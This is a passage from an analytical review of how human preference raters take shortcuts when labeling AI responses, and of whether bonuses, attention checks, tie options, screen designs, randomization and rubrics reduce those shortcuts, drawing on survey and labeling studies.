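The 18.6% figure also has problems. To get it, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and compared majorities. In an appendix, 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent half of raters voted, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 is about 11% of them, and the two counts combined are about 18.7%, close to the 18.6%. Dropping any half of the raters will change some verdicts on divisive prompts, and there is no figure for how many would change if half were dropped at random.

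The researchers also tried to predict the ratio from raters' age, education, income, politics, psychological traits and other characteristics. None had more than a tiny effect. About half of the variation in the ratio was between themes and only about a tenth between people, which suggests that developers could not solve the problem by screening out a certain kind of person. The result for education counts slightly against Krosnick's theory, which predicts less satisficing among more able people, but the ratio is a poor test of the theory because it may give better scores to raters who don't differentiate.

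More direct repeats would be cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing raters 5% to 8% of their items again, at least 20 items later, and estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. This is a good way to measure the reliability of a whole dataset but a much worse way to decide which raters to dismiss. They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. With 20, a rater who agrees with herself 68% of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere from 48% to 88%.

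### Should raters be allowed to say "don't know"?

If some raters have no opinion, the obvious remedy is to let them say so, though survey researchers have argued about this for decades. In experiments around 1980, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked Americans about a farm bill that almost nobody could have known about. About three in ten gave an opinion, and far fewer did when the question explicitly offered a no-opinion option. On one view, leaving out that option leads people to report opinions they don't have.

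Krosnick's theory suggests the opposite danger, that people may choose "don't know" to avoid thinking. In 2002 he and his colleagues reported nine experiments in three household surveys. The people most likely to choose a no-opinion option were those with less education, those who put in little effort, and those answering questions late in the survey. Leaving the option out didn't make people's answers less consistent over time. The researchers concluded that offering it may not improve the data and may lose some real opinions. The two sets of findings are compatible if most people can form an opinion on ordinary survey topics but not on an obscure bill. So whether raters should have the option probably depends on how often they face pairs they can't judge.

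The evidence from labeling is thin. Eckman and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Beck and colleagues that gave half of the labelers a "don't know" option. Fewer than 3% chose it, and the distribution of labels didn't change. Eckman and colleagues take this as a preliminary sign that the option doesn't encourage satisficing. That seems fair, but such rare use could hardly have changed the distribution, and the low uptake doesn't show that the rest had an opinion. Some may have worried about losing work if they admitted ignorance.

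They also cite a study in which people labeled the relationships between things named in a text and could mark a label as uncertain. People marked labels as uncertain more often for some kinds of text than others, and the model trained on the labels performed worse on the same kinds. This suggests that the marks reflected real difficulty, because satisficing alone wouldn't predict which texts a model would do worse on.

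*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment in which people recruited online compared two videos and reported how confident they were. The researchers kept only the high-confidence answers because, in their experience, low confidence often comes from disengagement or rushing rather than real uncertainty. They don't test this, but a test would be easy to run. If "unsure" answers come from hard pairs, different raters should be unsure about the same pairs. If they come from low effort, they should be concentrated among particular raters, in fast answers, and late in a session.

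### What to do with a tie

Preference tasks offer a tie option more often than a "don't know" option. A rater who chooses "about the same" claims to have compared the responses, while one who chooses "don't know" says she couldn't. But a rater with no opinion may choose either.

Raters often choose ties when they can. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 148 of the 821 judgments that passed quality checks (18%) were ties, even though the researchers had shown each participant the 15 most different pairs out of 100. The share ranged from about 10% to 21% depending on which model wrote the responses, which suggests that the ties reflected the material as well as the participants' effort. This breakdown is only a rough guide, because no mix of the three models reproduces the paper's overall figures.

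Sliders have no tie option, but developers can treat close scores as ties afterward. Kirk and colleagues recommend counting one response as the winner only if it leads by at least 5 to 10 points, a threshold based on how people scored identical text. This prevents a reward model from learning from tiny differences in where someone let go of the slider.

It is less clear what to do with ties once they exist. Suppose that 30% of raters have no opinion on a pair and 80% of the rest prefer A. What a developer learns depends on how the raters without an opinion are handled:

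| Treatment of the 30% | Share for A | A's lead in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| They choose "tie", and the developer drops the ties | 80% | 1.39 |
| They choose "tie", and each tie counts as half a vote for each response | 71% | 0.90 |
| They have to choose, and choose at random | 71% on average | 0.90 |
| They have to choose, and all choose the longer response, B | 56% | 0.24 |

Dropping ties is sensible for measuring which response is more accurate, because raters who don't know add no information, but it exaggerates how much people care when the aim is to measure which response they prefer. If raters without an opinion are forced to choose and do so at random, the result is the same as counting each tie as half a vote for each response, apart from some added noise. A tie option therefore helps little when these raters would guess, and much more when they would all rely on the same cue.

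But the raters most likely to lean on a cue may also be the least likely to choose a tie. A rater who is guessing knows she has no opinion and can choose a tie, while one who has substituted an easier question has no reason to. Developers could check this by giving half of their raters a tie option and seeing whether length matters less in that group's remaining choices than in the other group's.

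## Do attention checks, pay and reminders reduce shortcuts?

Developers who suspect that raters are taking shortcuts usually try to make them work harder by paying for accuracy, checking that they are reading, or reminding them to take care. These measures should help if raters are satisficing, but if raters have substituted an easier question, they should help only when extra effort would let raters find the right answer.

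### What a month's income buys

The most demanding test of whether money reduces shortcuts comes from outside labeling. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, gave 1,236 university students in Nairobi problems that people often get wrong. Some sessions offered a bonus of 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30) for a correct answer, and others offered 13,000 shillings, more than the typical participant's monthly income. All the students had already answered a different kind of problem with no bonus.

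Some problems were like the bat-and-ball puzzle. Others asked people to use a base rate, as the Tom W. study did. In one, 1% of women have breast cancer, and a test detects 80% of cancers but gives a positive result for 9.6% of healthy women. A woman who tests positive has about an 8% chance of having cancer, but most people give a much higher figure. A third kind was the Wason task, in which people choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. The base-rate and Wason problems each came in an abstract version and a more familiar one, such as checking the ages of drinkers in a bar for the Wason task.

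| Problem | Extra time with the high bonus | Correct with the standard bonus | Change with the high bonus | Largest gain the data allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bat-and-ball type | 35% | 38% | +10 points | 18 points |
| Base rates, abstract | 47% | 11% | −3 points | 4 points |
| Base rates, familiar | 52% | 25% | +8 points | 18 points |
| Wason, abstract | 30% | 19% | −5 points | 3 points |
| Wason, familiar | 28% | 59% | +3 points | 14 points |

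The students tried harder for the bigger bonus, but their improvement was statistically significant only on the bat-and-ball type of problem, and they still got just over half of those wrong. The standard bonus didn't lengthen response times compared with no bonus, although this comparison is weaker because the unpaid problems always came first. A group of economists and Harvard students had predicted that performance would rise by about 25% with each increase in pay.

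Satisficing is a poor general explanation of these errors. If people who could solve a problem were only holding back effort, the high bonus should have helped the most able students most. Enke and colleagues found no reliable difference in the bonus's effect by college grades or intelligence test scores. They suggest that most of the problems require looking at them in the right way, which extra effort doesn't easily produce. The bat-and-ball type is the exception because its answers are easy to check.

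Extra effort may lead people away from an easy answer without leading them to a better one. On the abstract cancer problem, fewer students ignored the base rate completely and answered 80% with the high bonus than with the standard bonus, but no more of them got it right. This evidence is weak, because the high bonus made no such difference compared with no bonus.

Rating two responses falls somewhere between these problems. A rater who reads the long tax answer to the end, or looks up who pays tax on a gift, gains information that settles the question, so more effort could help her more than it helped the students with the cancer problem. It would help much less if she read everything but understood the tax rules poorly and trusted the answer that sounded more expert.

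### Paying people to check an AI's work

*Bias in the Loop* tested much smaller bonuses on a labeling task. The 2,784 participants looked at tables from company reports and judged whether a figure for greenhouse gas emissions was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves but presented them as extracted by an AI system. Each person judged ten tables, and the analysis used the last seven, four of which had a wrong figure.

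Half the participants learned that the most accurate 10% would get a £0.75 bonus on top of £1.95. The offer made no meaningful difference. In an earlier analysis in the dissertation by Beck, who led the study, the bonus raised the odds of a correct judgment by less than 2% among people who saw no early errors and didn't have to supply corrections. The margin of error allows a gain of about 3 percentage points at most.

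This was a weak test of motivation, because a person with an average chance of winning could expect 7.5 pence, less than 4% of her pay. But the pattern of errors suggests that a larger bonus would also have had a limited effect. Participants caught 82% of wrong figures that contained a slip such as swapped digits, and about 77% of those copied from the wrong cell. They caught only 31% when finding the error required understanding the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. Only 21% accepted the correct figure in one table, because recognizing that it was correct required specialist knowledge.

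On the hardest tables, people did worse than the 50% they would have got by guessing, so they were making the same mistake. They accepted a wrong figure from the AI in one case and rejected a right one in the other, so they weren't simply trusting it. Merging more labels would have made the result on those tables worse.

Extra work had a clearer effect. Half of the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. In the group without a bonus or early errors, this lowered the odds of marking a figure as wrong by 14%. Satisficing predicts this behavior and a similar one that survey researchers call motivated misreporting, in which respondents answer "no" to avoid follow-up questions.

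Overall accuracy, however, was 68% with the extra step and 66% without it, and the step lowered the odds of rejecting a correct figure by 21%. People who have to back up an objection apparently raise fewer objections, both good and bad. The missed errors would matter more on a batch where most of the suggested figures were wrong. *Bias in the Loop* suggests having one group judge the figures and another supply the corrections.

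Some participants had answered questions about AI and automation a week earlier. Those with more favorable views had 38% higher odds of missing a wrong figure and 11% lower odds of a correct judgment. They may have been partly answering "is the AI usually right?" instead of "is this figure right?", which would be substitution. They could also have been using their trust as a reason to check less. *Bias in the Loop* calls attitude the strongest predictor of performance, but in the dissertation's analysis, being among the fastest quarter of participants had about twice the effect on accuracy.

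### What carries over to preference labels

The burden effect should carry over to preference rating, because it depends on how much effort each answer takes, not on whether the answer is right. The effect of attitudes may not carry over, since a rater comparing two responses usually has no suggested answer to trust. Attitudes become relevant if a developer shows raters an AI judge's choice and asks them to confirm it.

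Bonuses are harder to transfer to preference rating because they require a way to judge which labels deserve one. The greenhouse gas figures had known answers, but for most preference pairs the only available standard is what other raters chose, and a bonus for agreement rewards any habit that most raters share. In the earlier voting example, two careful raters who are each right 85% of the time agree on about 75% of pairs. Two raters who follow length in 60% of their labels agree on 72%. The bonus would pay both pairs of raters almost equally, and if most raters followed length, a careful rater would lose money by disagreeing with them.

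Beck reviews the wider evidence on pay in labeling, which is mostly discouraging. Performance bonuses improved the data in one study but not in three others. Higher wages attract more workers and produce more labels, but several studies found no consistent gain in quality. Low wages may still harm quality, since workers in an online forum considered it more acceptable to rush through badly paid tasks than fairly paid ones. Decent pay is therefore worth offering for recruitment and fairness, but a small bonus is unlikely to reduce either kind of shortcut. Nobody in these studies offered preference raters a large bonus for accuracy on pairs with known answers, which would be a more informative test.

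### Attention checks

An attention check detects people who aren't reading, whatever their reason. *Instructional manipulation checks* (Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko, 2009) introduced one well-known kind. It looks like an ordinary question with a long instruction, but a cue within the instruction tells the reader to answer in an unusual way. People who skim give an ordinary answer and fail. The check is meant to reduce the noise they add, so that researchers can detect real effects more easily.

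A simpler kind of attention check tells the respondent which option to pick, for example "Choose yellow below". According to Kung et al. (2018), such items have been very successful at screening out careless respondents. They are therefore useful for finding the worst cases of strong satisficing, but respondents who pass may still be answering carelessly.

Taking a check could also change how a person answers afterward, as earlier experiments had found on reasoning tasks. Hauser et al. (2016) put a check either before or after survey questions known to produce satisficing and context effects. The effects were the same size in both positions, although the study had an 82% to 98% chance of detecting a modest difference of 0.3 standard deviations. In surveys, then, checks seem to identify satisficers without reducing satisficing. Judging which answer is more accurate is closer to a reasoning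 task than most survey questions are, so checks might affect raters differently.

Labeling projects more often hide items with known answers among the real ones. In the translation study by Mathur and colleagues, workers who failed such checks also gave scores that depended far more on the previous score, so the checks identified people who seemed to be saving effort. The checks may also make workers behave better, since Beck cites an experiment in which people cheated less when they sensed that someone could detect it.

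Whether known-answer pairs catch substitution depends on which pairs the developer chooses. Suppose that a project uses 20 such pairs and dismisses anyone who gets fewer than 15 right. The raters below are the invented ones from the voting example, whose deliberate judgments are right 85% of the time:

| Rater | Passes if the longer answer is always right | Passes if the shorter answer is always right |
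|---|---|---|
| Always judges deliberately | 93% | 93% |
| Guesses on 60% of pairs | 22% | 22% |
| Follows length on 60% of pairs | More than 99% | Less than 1% |

If the longer answer is right in every check, a rater who just picks the longer answer is more likely to keep her job than a careful one. This could easily happen by accident, because a developer who wants pairs with an obvious winner may pair a full, correct answer with a short, poor one. Checks can catch substitution only if many of them put the cue and the target attribute in conflict, as the Tom W. materials did.

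An ordinary attention check may reveal little about whether raters catch errors. Hosking and colleagues' raters nearly always noticed when a response belonged to a different request, but they missed most of the factual errors in confident responses. Removing inattentive raters can also leave the majority preference unchanged. If 40% of raters are careful, 40% always choose the longer answer and 20% guess, the correct short answer gets about 46% of the labels, assuming that 90% of careful raters choose it. After a perfect check removes everyone who guesses, it gets 45%.

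Attention checks are worth using against guessing and unread responses, but they need regular replacement because workers share tips about tasks in online forums. Ghafouri and colleagues claim that inconsistency persists among raters who pass the checks, which, if true, would be another sign of their limits.

### Prompts to slow down

In *Reducing speeding in web surveys by providing immediate feedback*, Conrad, Tourangeau and colleagues (2017) tested prompts that appear when someone answers a question too quickly to have given it much thought. Eckman and colleagues report that the prompts slowed respondents down without making them abandon the survey. The surveys ran between 2007 and 2010, when web surveys were newer to many people, and respondents may have become more used to dismissing pop-up messages since then.

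Eckman and colleagues recommend trying similar prompts with labelers, including reminders for people who keep choosing the same option. A time threshold is easy to justify for long responses. A typical NVIDIA pair has about a thousand words, which take two minutes to read even at 500 words a minute, so someone who labels it after 15 seconds can't have read it all.

It is uncertain what raters do with the extra time. Students in Nairobi spent far longer on problems without solving many more of them. Among people who faced the same stakes, an extra minute was associated with only about one more correct answer in a hundred. A rater paid by the pair may also learn the threshold and wait for it to pass before clicking. Like any general reminder, a prompt should help raters who have skipped text they could have judged and do almost nothing for those who substitute an easier judgment.

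Prompts to slow down seem a sensible, cheap remedy for very fast labeling. A developer should judge them by accuracy on known-answer pairs, because they will almost certainly make raters take longer whether or not the labels improve.

### Promises and reminders

A commitment statement asks people to promise, before they start, that they will read carefully and answer honestly. Like a bonus, it gives them a reason to care, which is the motivation part of Krosnick's theory, but it costs nothing and doesn't require questions with known answers. People may feel uncomfortable about breaking their promise.

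There are two reasons to expect modest results from asking raters to promise careful work. They make the promise at the start, when motivation is probably highest. People also tend to skip instructions, especially when they think they already understand the task, so a rater who has worked on fifty projects may tick the box as automatically as she accepts a website's terms. Repeating the promise halfway through might help when motivation drops, but it might also make raters more likely to tick the box without reading. A rater who unknowingly substitutes an easier question would believe she was keeping her promise.

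Explaining why the work matters may do more. Beck describes an experiment in which some workers learned that their labels would help medical research, while others got no explanation or heard that the researchers would throw the labels away. Workers who saw the task as meaningful were more likely to take part, labeled more and produced better labels. Many preference raters know little about what happens to their labels, so developers could easily test a short, true explanation. But the evidence is one experiment on a different task, and it shows at most that people cared more. The effect of commitment statements on preference labels is unknown, and developers would lose little by randomizing which raters see them.

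### Shorter sessions

Shorter sessions are meant to keep raters from losing motivation, so they fit Krosnick's theory better than reminders do. The survey evidence for them, including Galesic and Bosnjak's experiment on questionnaire length, is also stronger than the evidence for most other remedies.

Short labeling sessions can have a drawback that short surveys don't, because raters need time to get used to a task. Participants in *Bias in the Loop* averaged 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the rest, although the first three were always the same tables and may have taken longer to read. In the translation study, good workers' scores depended on the previous item most strongly at the start of a batch. If raters have to warm up again each session, splitting a day into many short sessions would mean that more labels are made while raters are still settling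 in.

*Bias in the Loop* acknowledges that ten tables were probably too few to tire anyone, so the study can't show how long a session should be. Avoiding very long sessions makes sense, but there is no evidence for a particular limit. A developer can find one by spreading known-answer pairs randomly through the day and checking when accuracy starts to drop. Stopping work early also reduces earnings for raters paid by the pair, unless the rate goes up or breaks are paid.

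### Screening by speed

A developer can look for shortcuts in paradata, such as the time a rater spends on each pair. Unlike tests, paradata need no extra items that raters could learn to recognize. Satisficing should be visible in paradata, but substitution should be harder to detect, since a rater can spend a long time judging tone instead of the attribute they were asked about.

Beck's effect sizes give limited support for screening out the fastest participants. Compared with the fastest quarter, the odds of a correct judgment were 31% higher in the second quarter, 33% higher in the third and 32% higher in the slowest. Time made a difference only between the fastest quarter and everyone else, which the near-zero correlation between time and accuracy doesn't show.

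The same records could not be used to find individual bad labels, because people spent an average of 55 seconds both on the tables they judged correctly and on those they got wrong. The figures also don't show that the fastest people were wrong because they were fast. Some may have been poor at reading tables and given up early, in which case making them wait would not help.

Fast answers can also be good. Zhang and Conrad describe research in which people who kept their opinion after hearing a counterargument had answered faster than people who changed it, probably because their opinions were more settled. Raters in the mouse-tracking study who agreed with each other also read slightly faster. A rule that drops the fastest 10% of labels would therefore remove some clear-cut pairs along with careless labels, leaving too many close calls in the dataset. It is safer to look for raters who are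 often impossibly fast and check their accuracy before dismissing them.

Eckman and colleagues also warn that collecting paradata raises privacy and ethical questions. A survey respondent who objects to a record of her mouse movements can close the page, but a rater who objects may have to give up the work.

### Who is left after screening

Removing raters changes whose judgments the reward model learns. In *Bias in the Loop*, accuracy varied with age, sex, ethnicity and attitude to AI. Dismissing the least accurate participants would have left a group more skeptical of AI, with fewer people under 35. That is acceptable if the only goal is accurate emissions figures.

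Uneven failure rates on attention checks are more of a problem when developers want to know what people prefer. Suppose that 30% of raters prefer short answers, and that they fail the checks 40% of the time while everyone else fails 10% of the time. After screening, they make up only 22% of raters, and the labels shift slightly toward longer answers, although nobody's preferences have changed. Developers could give the remaining raters in this group more weight, but only if they know who they are.

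Screening can also lead raters to misrepresent themselves. Beck cites a study in which about twice as many people said they had an autistic child when a task required it as when it didn't. If a project admits only raters with a certain background, some will falsely claim it to get the work, and attention checks won't expose them.

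## Does changing the question or the screen reduce shortcuts?

Pay and reminders encourage raters to try harder at the same task. Developers can also change the task to make the judgment they want easier or the shortcut harder to take. Survey designers have long done this by rewording questions, changing the options and rearranging the page. If raters are substituting an easier question, such changes could work better than encouragement, because substitution depends on the target attribute being hard to judge and another attribute coming easily to mind.

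### Separate questions instead of a list

Some rating screens show a list, such as possible faults in a response, and ask the rater to tick all that apply. A rater who wants to save effort can tick one fault and move on. If the screen instead asks a separate yes-or-no question about each fault, she has to answer every time.

Smyth, Dillman and colleagues (2006), in *Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys*, compared the two formats 16 times among students at Washington State University. Students selected an average of 5.0 options when they answered yes or no to each one, and 4.1 when they ticked options on a list. They selected more options in the yes/no format in all 16 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 15. In the web surveys, the yes/no format also took two and a half times as long on average. Clicking "no" explains some of the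 extra time, but Smyth and colleagues think students also considered each option more carefully.

The behavior of students who ticked a list supports this explanation. Those who took no longer than average favored options near the top of the list in eight of ten comparisons, while the slower students did so in only one. Krosnick's theory predicts that people who stop at the first acceptable answers will favor early options. The slower students also marked more options, 5.6 on average compared with 3.7, but this difference proves little because ticking more boxes itself takes time.

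Smyth and colleagues tested whether the yes/no format leads people to say "yes" just to be agreeable. They added a "neutral" or "don't know" option to two questions, and it drew no answers away from "yes". But they had no independent record of the truth, so they couldn't show that the extra answers were accurate.

The size of the effect varies a lot. MeasuringU's *Comparing Select-All-That-Apply with Two Yes/No Item Formats* lists differences from 0.05% to 24% in how often people select an option. This range is only a rough guide. The article gives a difference of under 1% for Smyth and colleagues, but selecting 5.0 rather than 4.1 of about 12.5 options is a difference of roughly 7 percentage points. MeasuringU also reports that the Pew Research Center, a large American polling organization, has adopted the yes/no format as policy.

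With a list of faults, the rater in the tax example might tick "too long" for answer B and never consider "contains a factual error". A separate question about each fault would make her consider both, but it wouldn't make her look up the tax rule. Hosking and colleagues' raters had to say whether each response contained a factual error, and they still missed most of the errors.

### The same idea with hate-speech labels

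Christoph Kern and colleagues tested the idea on labeling in late 2022 for *Annotation Sensitivity*. They randomly assigned 917 people to five screen designs and collected three labels per design for each of 3,000 tweets. A tweet could contain hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. They trained BERT, a language model that is very small by today's standards, on each set of labels. The table gives each model's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on tweets that people marked and its accuracy on tweets they didn't (0.5 is chance). The test tweets were new to the models and had labels from all five designs.

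| Screen design | Marked offensive | Marked hate speech | Model accuracy, offensive | Model accuracy, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 0.772 | 0.690 |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 0.792 | 0.704 |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 0.802 | 0.681 |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% | 0.797 | 0.701 |
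| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 0.794 | 0.696 |

People marked fewer tweets with either label when both options were on one screen, much as Smyth's students ticked fewer options on a list. Satisficing could explain this, since the hate-speech button came first and some people may have clicked it and ignored the other. Alternatively, seeing the two categories together may have made people think about how they differ and treat them as alternatives. Kern and colleagues can't separate these explanations, and they regret not including a one-screen version with the buttons reversed.

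It is less clear that separate screens produced better training data. Eckman and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the experiment, cite it as evidence that they did, based on a comparison of the first two designs. But the one-screen model was clearly worse only for offensive language. On a second measure, how well a model ranks marked tweets above unmarked ones, it did slightly better than the other four models for hate speech. Kern and colleagues conclude that no design is clearly superior, which is the safer interpretation. Nobody knew the correct labels, and four-fifths of the test labels came from the other designs, which may have put the one-screen model at a disadvantage. However, none of the models did better on labels from its own design, which makes this less of a concern.

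The designs also affected the labels more than the models. For hate speech, agreement between any two designs was between 0.48 and 0.60 for the majority labels, where 1 is perfect, and between 0.75 and 0.84 for the predictions of models trained on those labels. Different people labeled the tweets in each design, so much of the disagreement in the labels was probably noise, which training averaged out.

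### Scales that name what they measure

Surveys often ask people how much they agree with a statement, because the same scale then works for every topic. Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010) explain why this makes answering harder in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*. Someone who reads "My overall health is excellent" has to work out that the question is about how good her health is, judge how good it is, and then translate that judgment into a level of agreement. If the question is "How would you rate your health?", with options from "excellent" to "bad", she can skip the translation.

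The translation can also go wrong. A person who disagrees that she is "generally a happy person" may be unhappy, may be neither happy nor unhappy, or may be happy all the time and find "generally" too weak. "Strongly disagree" could mean that she is very unhappy or that she is very sure of her answer. These scales also invite acquiescence, the tendency to agree regardless of content.

Earlier studies comparing the two kinds of scale had given mixed results. Saris and colleagues used the European Social Survey to ask people about the same topics in different formats, giving random groups different versions. Answers on agree/disagree scales were of much lower quality, meaning they were less reliable and depended more on the format of the question. According to Sociometric Research Foundation's *The Choice of Response Scales*, this held in most of the countries, and giving agree/disagree scales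 more than five points didn't improve them. Lelkes and Weiss (2015) note in *Much ado about acquiescence* that the American National Election Study has since moved some questions to item-specific options.

Preference tasks have less to gain from item-specific scales because most already use them. On NVIDIA's six-grade scale, for example, raters choose which response is better and by how much. The finding matters more when a rater has to confirm a statement, such as "This response is safe" or an AI judge's verdict. Asking "How safe is this response?" would remove the temptation to agree, but a rater who can't tell whether a response is safe would still have to judge it by something else.

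### What random order can and can't fix

Most comparison tasks can show the two responses in random order. The label model shows exactly what that achieves. Let *m* be the part of a rater's log-odds that depends on the responses themselves, which is the label model without its position term. If A appears first half the time, its long-run share of the labels is

$$\bar{P}(A) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-(m+\beta_p)}} + \frac{1}{1+e^{-(m-\beta_p)}}\right]$$

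This is above one half whenever *m* is positive, however large the position weight β<sub>p</sub> is. Favoring one side can therefore shrink A's lead but can't reverse it. With random order, the satisficing rater in the tax example (*m* = 0.3) chooses A 57% of the time, the same, to the nearest percent, as with no position habit. If her β<sub>p</sub> were 3 instead of 0.6, she would choose A only 51.4% of the time, and a developer would need nearly thirty times as many labels as with no position habit to detect A's lead with the same confidence.

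Randomizing response order doesn't change the substituting rater's choices, because length is part of *m*. Randomization breaks the link between a nuisance factor and the response, but the only way to change a response's length is to rewrite it.

The same difference matters when developers train a reward model. The model scores the text of a response without information about which side of the screen it appeared on. If the order is random, position isn't linked to anything in the text, so the model can't learn to reward it, but it can still learn to reward length.

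Random order therefore takes no extra effort and removes the risk that a preference for one side will skew the results, though preference raters have shown little sign of favoring a side. It also helps with analysis, because without it, when one side wins more often, developers can't tell whether raters favor that side or whether the better responses were there.

Developers can also randomize the order of the pairs. Eckman and colleagues point out that one item can still influence the next, but random ordering stops any single sequence from affecting every rater in the same way. Random ordering is incompatible with active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the items to label next.

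### Finding out what raters think the question means

Before a large survey, designers often hold cognitive interviews, in which a few people try the questions and say aloud how they understood each one. Eckman and colleagues report that many survey designers spend weeks or months testing and revising their wording, then run a small pilot to check response times and how often people answer "don't know". They suggest that developers do the same with the instructions they give raters.

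In the tax example, a few interviews would probably reveal that some raters take "more accurate" to mean "contains more true statements". The developer could then ask which response "gives the user fewer wrong answers to her question". Rewording the question fixes the misunderstanding, which bonuses and attention checks cannot do. Interviews are much less likely to expose substitution, because a rater who judged by tone will sincerely say she understood the question to be about accuracy. An interviewer who watches her compare a pair of responses may notice that she never checks a fact, but being watched may also make her check more.

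Eckman and colleagues also draw on survey research to recommend that questions need no more than an eighth-grade reading level and include any definitions in their text, because people seldom click to see them. The rating screen for InstructGPT seems to have put extra information behind links or pop-up notes for three of its questions. Examples also need care because survey respondents shown only common examples tend to leave out less common items. A rater whose guidelines illustrate factual errors with wrong dates and names may not mark a wrong conclusion about tax. Eckman and colleagues knew of no research on whether simpler wording improves labels.

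### One response at a time, or two?

Developers mostly collect comparisons, partly because they believe people are more reliable at comparing two things than at scoring one. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested this belief in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, using 33 graduate students and 720 pairs from HH-RLHF. Two students judged each pair in both formats at different times. In one format, they scored each response from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose the better response, or neither, and rated how much better it was.

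Neither single scores nor comparisons were clearly more reliable. Agreement between the two students, measured by a kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.48 for single scores and 0.43 for comparisons. The students made the same choice 59% of the time when they compared the responses directly, and 54% of the time when Dsouza and Kovatchev converted their single scores into choices. They disagreed badly on 9.8% of single scores and 13% of comparisons.

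A student's scores and direct choice gave the same result (A, B or neither) for only 60% of pairs. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the formats may measure different things. But when participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated one format after three days, they favored the same response only 68% of the time. Ordinary inconsistency could therefore explain much of the difference between formats. To test this, the students would have had to do each format twice.

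A second result has the same problem. The pairs that produced bad disagreements in one format overlapped little with those in the other. The overlap was 0.25, where 1 is complete overlap and unrelated sets would give roughly 0.1 to 0.15. Dsouza and Kovatchev infer that difficulty depends more on the format than on the pair, but random slips by the two students would also produce a low overlap.

The study's individual ratings helped separate position from quality. Students chose the first response in 43% of comparisons and the second in 37%, but they had also scored the first responses higher when rating each response on its own, so those responses were probably better.

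In theory, the format could affect raters' reliance on length in particular. Length is a more accessible heuristic attribute when two responses are side by side, because raters can see at a glance which is longer, whereas a single response has nothing beside it to make it look long. Dsouza and Kovatchev didn't measure the effect of length. Their instructions also deliberately left "quality" undefined, so there was no way to tell which format produced more accurate labels.

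### Rubrics against comparisons

A rubric lists criteria for quality, each worth some points. *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared rubrics with pairwise choices, using 51 practicing lawyers and 30 legal tasks such as analyzing a deposition transcript or drafting a memo. For each task, the researchers instructed an AI model to write three outputs, one "excellent", one "good" and one "intermediate" in respects such as depth, precision and completeness. On each task, a lawyer either scored the three outputs with a rubric written by legal experts or compared them two at a time.

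| | Rubric | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per judgment | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |
| How often the judgment favored the higher level (ties count as half) | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Match with the intended order after pooling lawyers (1 is perfect) | 0.150 | 0.908 |

Comparisons look almost perfect in the last row, but that figure comes from pooling about 17 lawyers' choices for each comparison. Taking the majority of that many choices turns a modest shared tendency into a near-certain result, whether that tendency is good judgment or a preference for length.

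Length is a plausible explanation here. The higher-level output was longer in 99.3% of comparisons, and the "excellent" outputs were typically about twice as long as the "intermediate" ones. To separate length from quality, Yang and colleagues had the model rewrite the lower-level output so that it was longer than the excellent one by roughly as much as it had been shorter. Twelve of the lawyers then repeated 300 of their earlier comparisons with the rewritten outputs. They chose the excellent output 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%.

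Yang and colleagues assume that being longer had helped the excellent output exactly as much as being shorter now hurt it. If *L* is the effect of length and *Q* the effect of everything else, then

$$0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad 0.437 = 0.5 + Q - L$$

so *L* is 0.133 and *Q* is 0.070. Length accounts for 0.133 of the original 0.203 advantage over guessing, or about 66%. With so few lawyers the uncertainty is wide, and the share could be anywhere from about 43% to 94%. The 66% describes the lawyers' advantage over chance. It doesn't measure how much of the gap between comparisons and rubrics was due to length.

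This is better evidence about length than most because the researchers changed the length themselves and set it against the intended quality. But they didn't simply pad the text, and a longer legal memo may contain more useful analysis, in which case the lawyers were right to like it. The label model also assumes that a bigger difference in length has a bigger effect, but in the original comparisons the higher-level output did about as well when it was slightly longer as when it was much longer.

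There are also some signs that lawyers saved effort. Yang and colleagues suggest that comparisons may have been quick partly because lawyers relied on cues such as length. Some of the time saved came from not rereading outputs, since each appeared in two of the three comparisons. Lawyers chose the higher-level output in 70.8% of the slower comparisons and 64.9% of the quicker ones, as satisficing would predict.

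Surprisingly, lawyers with twenty years or more of practice chose the higher level only 55.7% of the time, compared with 74.3% for those with four to seven years. If the intended order is correct, the more experienced lawyers were worse at judging legal work, but if it mostly reflects length, they may have been less influenced by length. The difference may also be chance, since the most experienced group had only seven lawyers.

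The rubrics' poor result also has two possible explanations. On about three-quarters of the criteria, outputs from different levels received the same number of points. The rubrics may have been too coarse to register differences in depth. Or the outputs may have differed little in checkable substance, in which case the rubrics were right to score them alike and the comparisons picked up length and style. Scoring the lengthened outputs with the same rubrics would help decide between these explanations. If the scores hardly changed, rubrics would be a good defense against length bias, even though they recovered the intended order poorly.

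### Does splitting a judgment remove the shortcut?

Rubrics, separate yes/no questions and ratings of particular qualities all split one judgment into parts. A rater can still answer each part from her overall impression, as Hosking and colleagues' raters seem to have done when they marked more factual errors in responses that were merely off topic.

Averaging the scores for separate parts doesn't remove a halo, an overall impression that affects all of them. Suppose each score has random error with a variance of 1, and a shared halo adds a variance of 0.5. The halo makes up a third of the error variance in one score. Averaging five scores cuts the random variance to 0.2 but leaves the halo variance at 0.5, so the halo makes up 71% of the remaining error variance. The average is steadier than any single score, which could give the developer too much confidence in it.

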